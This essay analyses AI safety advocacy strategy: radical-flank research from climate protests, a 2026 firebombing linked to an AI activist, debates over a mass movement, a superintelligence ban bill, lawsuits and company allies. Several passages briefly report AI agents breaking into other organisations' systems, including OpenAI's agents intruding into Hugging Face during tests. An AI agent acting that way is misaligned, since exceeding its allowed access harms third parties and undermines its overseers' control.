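Moderates have some control over how separate from radicals they look. The preprint *They're going too far* describes an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, representative by age, gender and region, in which a moderate climate group either distanced itself from radicals or endorsed their actions. The radicals' presence raised support for the moderates only when the moderates distanced themselves. Participants then saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more. The preprint's summary gives the direction of this effect but not its size.

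Many organisations would rather say nothing about the radicals. The moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiments made no comment on the radicals and still gained, so silence may be harmless as long as nobody is trying to connect the two groups, but in politics somebody often is. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) describes how the British government and right-leaning newspapers tried to link Just Stop Oil, a group known for blocking roads and disrupting sports events, with the Labour Party. Simpson and colleagues expect that if opponents convince the public that two groups are one, the moderates' gain will shrink and could become a loss.

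### Real campaigns

Experiments use unfamiliar groups and measure first impressions. Social Change Lab, which researches protest, could study a real campaign because it knew in advance that Just Stop Oil would disrupt the M25, the motorway around London, in the week of 7 November 2022. The polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample just before and just after the protests, and 1,415 people answered both times. Support for Friends of the Earth, the moderate group in the study, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

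The UN climate summit COP27 was taking place at the same time, so the rise in support can't be attributed to the protests alone. Social Change Lab therefore checked whether people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil had also become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. They had, but the link was weak. Each additional point of awareness was associated with an additional 0.09 of a point of support (p = 0.007). Average awareness rose by only 0.21 of a point, so even if the link is causal, it accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support.

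The link may not be causal. People who followed climate news more closely that fortnight could have noticed both groups without either affecting the other. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil had no positive link with support for climate policies, which makes general climate coverage a less likely explanation. That is reasonable, but coverage could improve a charity's standing without changing anyone's views on policy. The survey also asked about both groups together, which may have sharpened the contrast between them.

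In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) followed German media over a longer period. They used a language model, checked against human raters, to classify the attitude towards Fridays for Future in 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments. Fridays for Future mostly holds authorised marches, while the more radical Last Generation blocked roads. The researchers compared the effect of coverage of Last Generation with that of coverage of Fridays for Future itself, so that they would not credit the radicals with changes that any climate protest might bring.

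Within a 30-day window, more coverage of Last Generation was associated with more favourable treatment of Fridays for Future in news articles and in comments at left-leaning outlets, but with more hostile comments at right-leaning outlets. The gains did not last, and the long-term effect on comments at left-leaning outlets was negative. People who comment on news articles are an unusual group, and 88% of the comments at right-leaning outlets were unfavourable to begin with. Still, the split suggests that averages could mislead a movement that needs votes from both parties, because gains on one side can't simply offset losses on the other.

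| Study | What the radicals did | How separate the groups looked | Support for moderates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animals | Blockades, blood on streets, calls for violence | Different groups; moderates silent | Up 0.14 standard deviations |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | Property damage, stones thrown at cars | Different groups; moderates silent | Up 0.14 standard deviations |
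| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | Harassment, an injury | No shared history mentioned | Up 0.50 standard deviations |
| Dasch and colleagues, US | Riot, vandalism, destruction of property | Former allies who had split | Up 0.16 standard deviations, not significant |
| *They’re going too far* | Radical climate action | Moderates distanced themselves or endorsed | Up only with distancing |
| Social Change Lab | Motorway protests | Well-known, separate groups | Weak positive link |
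| Mayrhofer and colleagues | Road blockades, vandalism | Well-known, separate groups | Briefly up in news and on the left, down on the right |

### Support for the group, the cause or the policy

Some of the disagreement about radical flanks comes from measuring different things. Three experiments in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, found that tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property lowered support for the cause itself. If that always happened, moderates could become more popular within a movement that was losing public support.

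Other researchers have not found this wider damage. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics made no difference to participants' views on climate policy or their own plans to eat less meat. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Participants thought worse of activists who blockaded and spray-painted property than of those who held a peaceful rally, but the researchers found no evidence that support for the wider climate movement fell.

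Berglund and colleagues distinguish between effects on public opinion and on public policy, and between effects on a movement's demand and on the movement itself. They argue that Just Stop Oil made new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue and did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's net zero policies. Its effects on support for the climate movement and on the state's treatment of protesters were less clear. In July 2024 a court sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison.

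Press coverage also matters because most people learn about protests from the news. The most common subject labels on articles about Just Stop Oil were civil unrest and crime, and 31% of the *Daily Mail*'s print articles about the group contained at least one word from a list of insults such as "zealots" and "clowns". Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, tested whether such language affects donations. They paid 1,907 people in Britain for a short counting task and had them read a neutral or hostile report about moderate or radical climate activists. Participants then chose how much of their earnings to give to a climate charity.

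Participants who read a neutral report donated 22.9% and those who read a hostile one donated 20.2%, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.052). The difference between tactics was smaller, with donations of 20.9% for radical tactics and 22.1% for moderate ones (p = 0.383). Yet participants rated the radical tactics much less acceptable, at 42 out of 100 compared with 58. People may disapprove of a protest without changing what they give to the cause. Each participant read about only one kind of activist, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a radical flank. But most people come across a protest in a similar way, in a single story with no moderate group for comparison.

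### Threats and attacks connected with AI

The alleged threat behind OpenAI's office lockdown dates from November 2025. Common Dreams' *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, attributes it to someone once associated with Stop AI, not to a current senior member. Both descriptions could be accurate if the person had already left the group. The public accounts do not report a court finding on the allegation.

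A more serious incident followed on 10 April 2026, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at about 3:45 in the morning. It set fire to an outside gate but hurt nobody. Shortly after five, police went to OpenAI's headquarters, where a man was threatening to burn the building down, and recognised him as the suspect in the attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's home attacked with Molotov Cocktail*. They arrested the man, a 20-year-old from Texas, who faced charges including attempted murder and arson.

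The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) describes the suspect as a likely follower of PauseAI who had written essays about human extinction, including one about a "warrior" willing to kill for ideas. The previous December, he had written on PauseAI's Discord chat server that it was "time to actually act". A moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban, and PauseAI later removed him from the server. None of this shows that he had a role in PauseAI or that anyone there knew of a plan. Stop AI condemned the attack and said that, as far as it knew, nobody ever associated with Stop AI was involved.

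In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought she might be a co-conspirator (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). On 8 July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, where a California court decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. New details about the suspect's mental health also emerged that day (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). At that point no court had ruled on whether he was guilty or how far his beliefs about AI explained the attack.

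Thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours on 10 August, and the protest ended in arrests (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). The occupation was closer to the blockades in the climate studies than to a firebombing.

Altman initially connected the April attack with a recent critical profile of him, and wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". Opponents of regulation could easily extend that argument to anyone who warns that AI may kill everybody. In its strongest form, the argument is that a person who believes a company is about to end the human race may come to see violence as self-defence, so those who spread the belief bear some responsibility for any violence that results. Campaigners can answer that this reasoning would rule out honest warnings about any sufficiently grave danger, and that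 a warning can be true even if someone commits a crime in response to it.

### What carries over to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that a group loses public support when it uses aggressive tactics itself. This pattern appears in several countries and for several causes, and nothing about AI suggests an exception. The advice to keep a distance from such tactics probably applies too. An occupation or a blocked entrance would be unlikely to do much harm to public support for a group like Encode, as long as people knew that Encode had nothing to do with it.

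But most people probably don't know AI groups well enough to compare the radicals with the moderates. About 87% of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil even before the M25 protests, and Friends of the Earth is decades old. Social Change Lab suspects that the positive effect works best in large movements, where the difference between radicals and moderates is clearer. A voter who hears about a firebomb but has never heard of ARI or Encode has no moderate group to compare with the attacker, and may come to associate "AI safety" with the attack.

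The violence also differs in severity. The invented activists threw stones, rioted and damaged a mayor's house, but none of them was charged with attempted murder. It would be reckless to assume that a small gain from property damage would persist or grow with worse violence. Dasch and colleagues also cite research in which a radical flank made repression more likely for both moderates and radicals. AI groups might face a milder version, such as tighter security and fewer meetings at the companies whose staff they need to persuade.

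AI moderates also often share the radicals' central factual claim, which makes it harder for them to set themselves apart than it is for a climate charity that rejects vandalism. A policy group that thinks AI could cause human extinction can firmly reject violence, but it still agrees with the April suspect about the danger. Groups that argue mainly from national security or consumer protection are less exposed to this problem, whatever their staff privately believe.

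The studies also measured ordinary people's attitudes, but the fate of an AI bill often depends on a few dozen legislators and their staff. They may know that PauseAI, Stop AI and Encode are separate organisations, which should keep them from confusing the moderates with the radicals. Legislators also have to worry about how a vote will look in an opponent's advertisement, however, so the public's confusion still matters.

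A moderate group loses almost nothing by condemning violence, and the condemnation is more believable if the group already enforced rules against violence. PauseAI could point to its moderator's warning four months before the attack, though a critic could ask why the user was still on the server. Whether a moderate group should distance itself from lawful radicals is a harder choice. The Austrian result concerned radical action such as vandalism, so it gives ARI little reason to denounce a peaceful PauseAI march. By doing so, ARI could also lose allies whose criticism and support it may need later.

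## Should AI safety groups build a mass movement?

Peaceful marches probably do little harm to moderate AI groups, but that doesn't mean these groups should try to organize mass protests. Some campaigners want to turn public unease about AI into a mass movement whose members protest, lobby and vote on the issue. Others who share their fears think the attempt would backfire. Much of the argument dates from 2025, before the agent incidents and the midterm elections provided much evidence to test it.

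### Why legislators might need a push

Legislators who back rules for frontier AI developers antagonise rich companies, and until recently no large group of voters rewarded them for it. Safety groups had good arguments and usable bill text, but few voters behind them. In *The AI safety movement needs normies* (Transformer, spring 2026), Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that have organised will shape the law. If safety advocates stay out of ordinary politics, he expects Congress to leave out their concerns.

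Insider advocacy has also produced gains that proved easy to reverse. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included transparency rules, and Donald Trump rescinded it. The EU's AI Act included testing and transparency requirements that safety advocates had championed from inside regulatory bodies, but by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the Act, Transformer reported. A movement might have made it politically harder to rescind the order or weaken the Act. The executive order is a weak example, though, because any president can cancel a predecessor's order, however popular it is.

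A 2025 report by Social Change Lab, quoted in Transformer, described most AI advocacy as slow, led by experts and cut off from the wider public. Social Change Lab argued that movements suit a technology that develops fast and affects many parts of life, because they can press companies and governments on several concerns at once. It also believed the public wanted more caution. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. But people who favor regulation in a survey may not be willing to put effort into a movement.

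Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, says a pause is already popular and his group's job is to turn that popularity into action. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British abolitionists, who lobbied Parliament and built popular support against a trade deeply embedded in the economy. It took them 20 years from their first committee to win the 1807 ban on the slave trade, and about three more decades to end slavery itself. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years would need a much faster movement.

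### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht makes the fullest argument against building a mass movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). He thinks that AI safety already has two political assets, sincere public support and credible experts, and that a movement would put both at risk.

Leicht worries that useful policy demands change faster than a movement can. People join a movement for a vague idea and a specific demand, and they tend to see any change in the demand as betrayal. But the right rules for AI depend on changing technical facts, such as how much computing power goes into training a model versus running it. He says a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a training threshold of roughly 10²⁵ operations, would already be stuck with an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits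 because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but AI safety campaigners have no comparable way to see whether the risk of extinction is falling.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, partly supports his argument. Its House version sets the threshold for advanced systems at 10²⁵ operations, The Standard reported, although a new AI secretary would adjust the figure every year. But the sponsors were also able to change details without changing the main demand. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that could match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. That definition might have covered models already on sale. In the version they introduced, AI had to exceed human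 performance across most domains, or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, to count as superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

Supporters of a ban could keep the same slogan. Leicht's objection therefore applies more strongly to a mass movement for audits and safety standards. These need constant revision, and they are too modest to rally a crowd, as Leicht says of transparency rules.

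He also expects other causes to gradually take over the movement. He thinks few people will march about losing control of AI, so organisers will have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies in general, and that those causes are easier to campaign on.

Public concern about AI grew in 2026, but much of the growth was about issues other than safety. In a poll described in the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. On 9 November, climate and community groups protested at Anthropic's New York offices, where police arrested five people for blocking an employee entrance. The protesters worried that Anthropic's planned stock market flotation and the wider AI boom could damage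 the economy, according to the Tom's Guide article *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

But these groups had their own causes from the start and didn't take over a safety organisation. Sanders even moved in the opposite direction when he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, which would have halted construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI.

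Six months later he and Casar proposed banning superintelligence itself, in a bill whose one-page summary doesn't mention data centres or jobs. A populist politician had moved closer to the safety field's main worry. But a larger movement would be a more tempting target, so the small groups of 2026 are only a limited test.

Leicht's third worry is astroturfing, which means presenting an organised and funded campaign as spontaneous public feeling. His example is the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to remove in 2025. He thinks it failed because senators believed that opponents such as the former White House adviser Steve Bannon were expressing genuine public feeling. If safety donors had spent the previous months organising the populist right, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed angry calls as manufactured. PauseAI did campaign against the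 moratorium, but Leicht thinks its role was too small compared with Bannon's to cause this problem. He argues that politicians value a few thousand activists mainly as a sign of wider public feeling, and that paid organising makes the sign less reliable.

Opponents have since made this accusation. The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed efforts to publicise AI risks as propaganda paid for with "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer. But politicians can now rely less on a movement to gauge public opinion, because they have polls, which a campaign can't easily fake. An NBC News poll in early 2026 found that voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and exit polls in November also found concern about AI. These polls don't show how many people would change their vote over AI.

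Finally, Leicht fears that protest will discredit experts by association. Most people know little about AI safety, so a visible mistake by protesters could define the whole field for them. He accepts research showing that radicals help moderates who look clearly separate from them, but thinks shared funders would make that separation impossible in AI.

The firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026 was close to the event he feared. But safety groups joined consumer groups in writing to the Senate that September, and senators kept discussing a duty of care for developers, so the attack evidently didn't shut the experts out. They may still have lost some meetings or allies because of it, and that summer's incidents with AI agents may have hidden the damage by making the experts' warnings more believable.

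An organisation can also run into this problem by hiring a campaigner. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

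### Do small protests lead to big ones?

Protest may also do more harm at some times than at others. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a forum post from early 2025, favours telling the public about extinction risk but calls PauseAI's protests premature. It argues that people are easiest to persuade the first time they hear about a subject, so if they first hear about extinction risk from what looks like a fringe protest, later and better arguments will have to overcome that impression.

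The post also describes how protests grow. Some people will turn up whatever others do, while others will come only after seeing a crowd of a certain size. Suppose 30 people will protest regardless, 40 more will join after seeing a crowd of 30, and another 200 will join after seeing a crowd of 80. The first protest draws 30 people and the second draws 70, but growth then stops because the last group needs to see 80. If news coverage makes that group willing to join after seeing only 60, the third protest draws 270. On this model, informing the public first could make later protests much larger.

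An organiser replied that small protests are the only way to get to big ones, and that nobody had shown that small protests backfire. Another commenter had taken part in protests against an American internet copyright bill and a German railway station, and remembered both starting large. A third pointed out that the station protests drew on a long local history of environmental campaigning. All three may be partly right, since organisations can build experience and contacts for years without attracting a crowd.

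Attendance figures for AI protests don't settle whether safety groups should build a mass movement. PauseAI's San Francisco protests drew a fairly constant 25 to 40 people, according to their organiser. In March 2026, Michael Trazzi organised a march in the same city called Stop the AI Race, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. Attendance may have grown, but it's still far below that of a mass movement.

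### Narrow groups with their own members

Leicht's alternative is groups that each speak for a particular constituency. He praises Encode for combining its identity as a youth organisation with campaigns for laws against child sexual abuse material. Others could speak for workers worried about automation or artists worried about copyright. Their narrow aims make them harder to take over, and a mistake by one is less likely to embarrass safety researchers.

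Groups with different priorities can act together when something threatens them all. In November 2025, more than 250 organisations, including parents' groups, unions, artists and environmentalists, asked Congress not to ban state AI laws, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). But they only had to agree on what to oppose, and agreeing on how a developer should test a model would be harder. An artists' group might also reasonably accept a bill that offered a good copyright deal but did nothing about loss of control.

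The alternative also fits poorly with Leicht's worry about astroturfing. He likes narrow groups partly because outsiders won't identify them mainly with AI safety. If safety donors paid for such groups, opponents could accuse them of being fronts. That accusation would be harder to make against PauseAI, whose name states its demand. Narrow groups are much less open to it when their members already care about the issue and their funding is public.

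### Jobs and data centres, or one cause?

People who want a movement disagree about what it should campaign on. In a 2025 Seismic poll reported by Transformer, existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. McCoy therefore expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He regards these as symptoms of one problem, that a few executives and investors hold a great deal of power and answer to nobody.

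Sherman similarly argues that a real movement has to actively recruit people who are worried about their children or a local data centre. He treats these concerns as "side roads" to extinction risk, which remains his main worry. A broader message might also bring in more women. Seismic found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, but few women work in AI safety, especially in technical jobs.

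William Lawrence's election to the House gives this approach some support, though he is only one member. Voters who cared about local data centres got a representative who also supports a pause.

The main risk is that the allies want different things. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem. He said the two sides struggle to agree on data centres' water use, for example. A local campaign may also end once the local problem is solved. If a company moves its data centre or pays for its own power supply, the neighbours may stop campaigning even though the company can still train the same model.

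*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, another forum post, objects to AI safety advocates airing their views on housing or the Middle East, on the grounds that each unrelated opinion puts off somebody who might have listened. It compares them to an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit Earth and then keeps posting about zoning reform, so that people start to doubt she believes her own warning. The post accepts that AI safety has to take part in politics on matters such as licensing and treaties.

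The post cites climate change as a warning, because it became a partisan issue in the United States despite threatening everyone. It attributes this to industries that had money at stake, remedies that happened to suit the left, and activists who also took up all the other progressive causes. It recommends that safety organisations stay formally nonpartisan and cultivate supporters in both parties.

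One commenter argued that refusing to ally with the left had already done harm, because people who worried about AI but had little suspicion of commercial motives went to work for AI companies and helped them race. Opponents of an alliance answered that many people on the left think AI is a scam that doesn't work, which makes them odd partners for a movement worried that AI may be too capable.

The asteroid comparison is convincing about zoning, but it doesn't settle whether to campaign on jobs, since AI itself could cause job losses. PauseAI US takes a middle course, which De Simone describes as welcoming people who worry about AI for any reason, provided they agree with the group's proposed solutions. This lets the group broaden its membership without adding demands. It also fits Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab's point that climate groups use very different tactics but share the goal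 of limiting warming. She wondered whether AI's various critics could ever find such a goal.

Broadening also carries a partisan risk. Democrats account for much of the rise in concern about AI's environmental impact, so a campaign that relies on that concern could lose Republicans such as Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, who have their own worries about AI. A campaign about children or jobs might avoid this risk more easily.

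### Pressure on the companies

The 2025 hunger strikers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India wanted to stop the development of superintelligence. They directed their protests at AI laboratories rather than governments, the usual target of climate hunger strikes. They could put pressure on the companies only by embarrassing them, and no company appears to have changed its plans. Trazzi, one of the strikers, pointed to the attention that protests like his received in the press and online.

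PauseAI's 2025 campaign over Google DeepMind's testing commitments made a smaller demand, which the company could have met without stopping its research. The campaign drew national headlines in Britain, as Leicht acknowledges, but it isn't clear whether Google DeepMind changed anything because of it. The demand was still well chosen, because it's easier to hold a company to a promise than to persuade it to abandon its main product.

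### From an open letter to a ban bill

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence could not change the law by itself, but famous signatories such as Prince Harry brought it attention. Within half a year, Sanders's data centre bill cited the statement, along with the institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. The bill has not become law.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further than the statement because its ban is permanent. Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released its Astra model, and was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced the bill as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day.

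The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Read literally, this could stop a developer from repairing a dangerous fault in an existing model unless the bill makes an exception.

After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who recklessly broke some of its provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

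Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a way to hold AI companies to their own commitments. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all said they would halt or delay work if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and the sponsors argue that the summer's incidents showed the models had reached that point. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

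The ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, replied that a ban would give up medical advances, scientific research and lower costs for families. Others in the technology industry objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill requires the government to seek such agreements, but the domestic pause wouldn't depend on them. In that respect it goes beyond PauseAI, which thinks no country should stop alone. Sanders answers that the United States and China could negotiate as Reagan and Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons.

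Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Trump told the United Nations that his government would only encourage superintelligence. In early November both bills were still in committee, and they will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won control of the next Congress, and Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters in the House, wants a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda. Even if her party agreed, Trump could veto the bill.

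The movement may have had little to do with Sanders's position. Yudkowsky and Soares met Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, a month before his data centre bill. The meeting may have influenced him, but it was a private briefing by experts, which is an inside tactic. Sanders also had a long record of opposing powerful billionaires, so he may have needed little persuading.

### The November lawsuit

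On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model.

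Their case rests on California's unfair competition law. They argue that the companies' business practices create a public nuisance and violate state policies on safe AI development and unauthorised access to computers. They cite a California law that stops developers from avoiding responsibility by saying an AI system acted autonomously. They also say they have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat, Boston 25 News reported. This matters because private plaintiffs can sue under the unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property.

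The plaintiffs' best evidence comes from the defendants, whose leaders have spoken publicly about the destruction of civilisation. Since the summer's incidents, the plaintiffs can also cite actual intrusions as well as predictions. The obvious objection is that they are asking one state judge to set policy for a national industry, largely to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet. A judge could find that the companies broke the law in particular incidents and still refuse to halt all progress.

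Meta declined to comment, and the other companies didn't respond immediately. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the injunction by the end of November.

The Alliance for Secure AI's part is surprising because it had declined to endorse the Sanders bill seven weeks earlier. The group may see an injunction as more measured because a judge can narrow or lift it, while the ban would be permanent. But a freeze on more capable models would be just as drastic while it lasted.

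Public officials have also gone to court. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and in September asked a judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, partly to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they follow human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. These cases could restrict OpenAI even if the non-profits lose their own lawsuits.

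### Attention gained and rules changed

| Tactic | Main demand | Attention gained | Rules changed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger strikes, 2025 | Stop developing superintelligence | Press and online coverage | None |
| PauseAI's Google DeepMind campaign, 2025 | Keep promises on testing | National headlines in Britain | None |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Conditional prohibition | Famous signatories; a citation in a Senate bill | None |
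| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Permanent ban and temporary pause | National coverage; support from some AI company staff | None; in committee in early November |
| Lawsuit against five developers, November 2026 | No systems beyond current capability | National coverage | None; no known ruling |

The attention a group draws to an issue can still help other groups win new rules. Rogers gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular and which said its direct action had failed. Social Change Lab credits the blockades with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate groups won real policy changes. The same could happen in AI, but showing that the blockades helped requires evidence that the moderate groups would have won less without them.

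In the spring of 2026, protesters were asking chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else did the same. By the autumn, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all voiced support for an industry-wide slowdown, the closest thing to a concession from AI companies. That protesters had asked for something similar first isn't enough to show that they caused it. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* places the executives' statements after a warning from an Anthropic employee that AI might kill everyone, and the statements also followed a summer in which agents broke into other organisations' systems. A voluntary slowdown would also leave the companies free to speed up again.

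## What do AI companies and their employees add as allies?

Advocacy groups disagree about whether to work with the executives who voiced support for an industry-wide slowdown in the autumn of 2026 while still building more capable models. A company can make a bill easier to write and perhaps to pass, but it also has commercial reasons to prefer some rules over others. Its employees may want something different, and a few have publicly criticised their employers or resigned.

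### What a company can supply

A frontier developer can show that a duty is feasible by performing it. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, goes beyond California and New York law by requiring regular reports on a developer's overall risks and regular work with independent evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their own risk reports, so neither could easily tell a legislator that such reports were impossible.

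In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded evaluators", outside specialists who work at a developer with a desk, a badge and much the same access as its own risk teams. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, although the company may remove sensitive information, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). OpenAI promised to do the same. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. People drafting a law can learn from this that it has to specify what a company may withhold.

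Companies also hold information that advocacy groups and other outsiders can't get. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that by early December, OpenAI had published figures on how the perplexity of its base models had changed over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a fall indicates progress, and OpenAI suggested using it to help judge how fast the field is moving.

But a company decides what to reveal. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, and Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). A company may also not know what its own systems are doing. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face found the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own tests (Nolan,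 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Finally, a company's support can help legislators who worry about harming an important industry, because they can tell critics that its leading firms asked for the rule. It also invites the charge that the industry wrote the rule. Such support had little effect in Congress in 2026. On 30 November, Amodei proposed federal legislation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, notes that there had been no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first appeal. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic.

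Companies can also act before a law exists. On 3 September, the lead sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California frontier AI safety laws asked all frontier laboratories to negotiate a framework for pacing AI development that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They thought AI would probably advance faster than governments could act, but they didn't see the framework as a substitute for legislation.

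However, competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and Amodei wants the US government to grant an exemption. Safety groups that support one would need to make sure it covered only safety, since companies could use the same meetings to fix prices or keep out newcomers.

### What the help costs

Advocates who need a company's endorsement may limit their demands to what the company is already willing to do. Amodei's November proposal would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If legislators required only what a company had shown to be practical, the wait would be less than a quarter of the shortest one he proposed. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI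 thought even the longer wait was too short.

New duties can also burden smaller rivals. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that smaller companies can't. Suppose testing and audits cost every company $20 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The large developer could gain from the rule even if its reasons for supporting it were unselfish.

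An exemption for small developers would remove most of this burden. Under ARI's threshold of $100 million a year in training costs, the start-up in this example would owe nothing. Sacks was especially worried about the many small custom models that businesses now use, but his strong objection to a rule covering all of them is weak when applied to a rule with a high threshold. Smaller models can be dangerous too, though, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. Advocates therefore have to choose between leaving some of that risk unregulated and giving the largest companies an advantage.

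Working with a company can also give it a better reputation than it deserves. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that approving models one at a time would lead to "safety-washing", in which companies continue dangerous work with official approval, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Evaluators are particularly vulnerable to being used this way, because after an accident a company can cite their involvement as proof that it was careful. Their best protection is the right to publish what they find.

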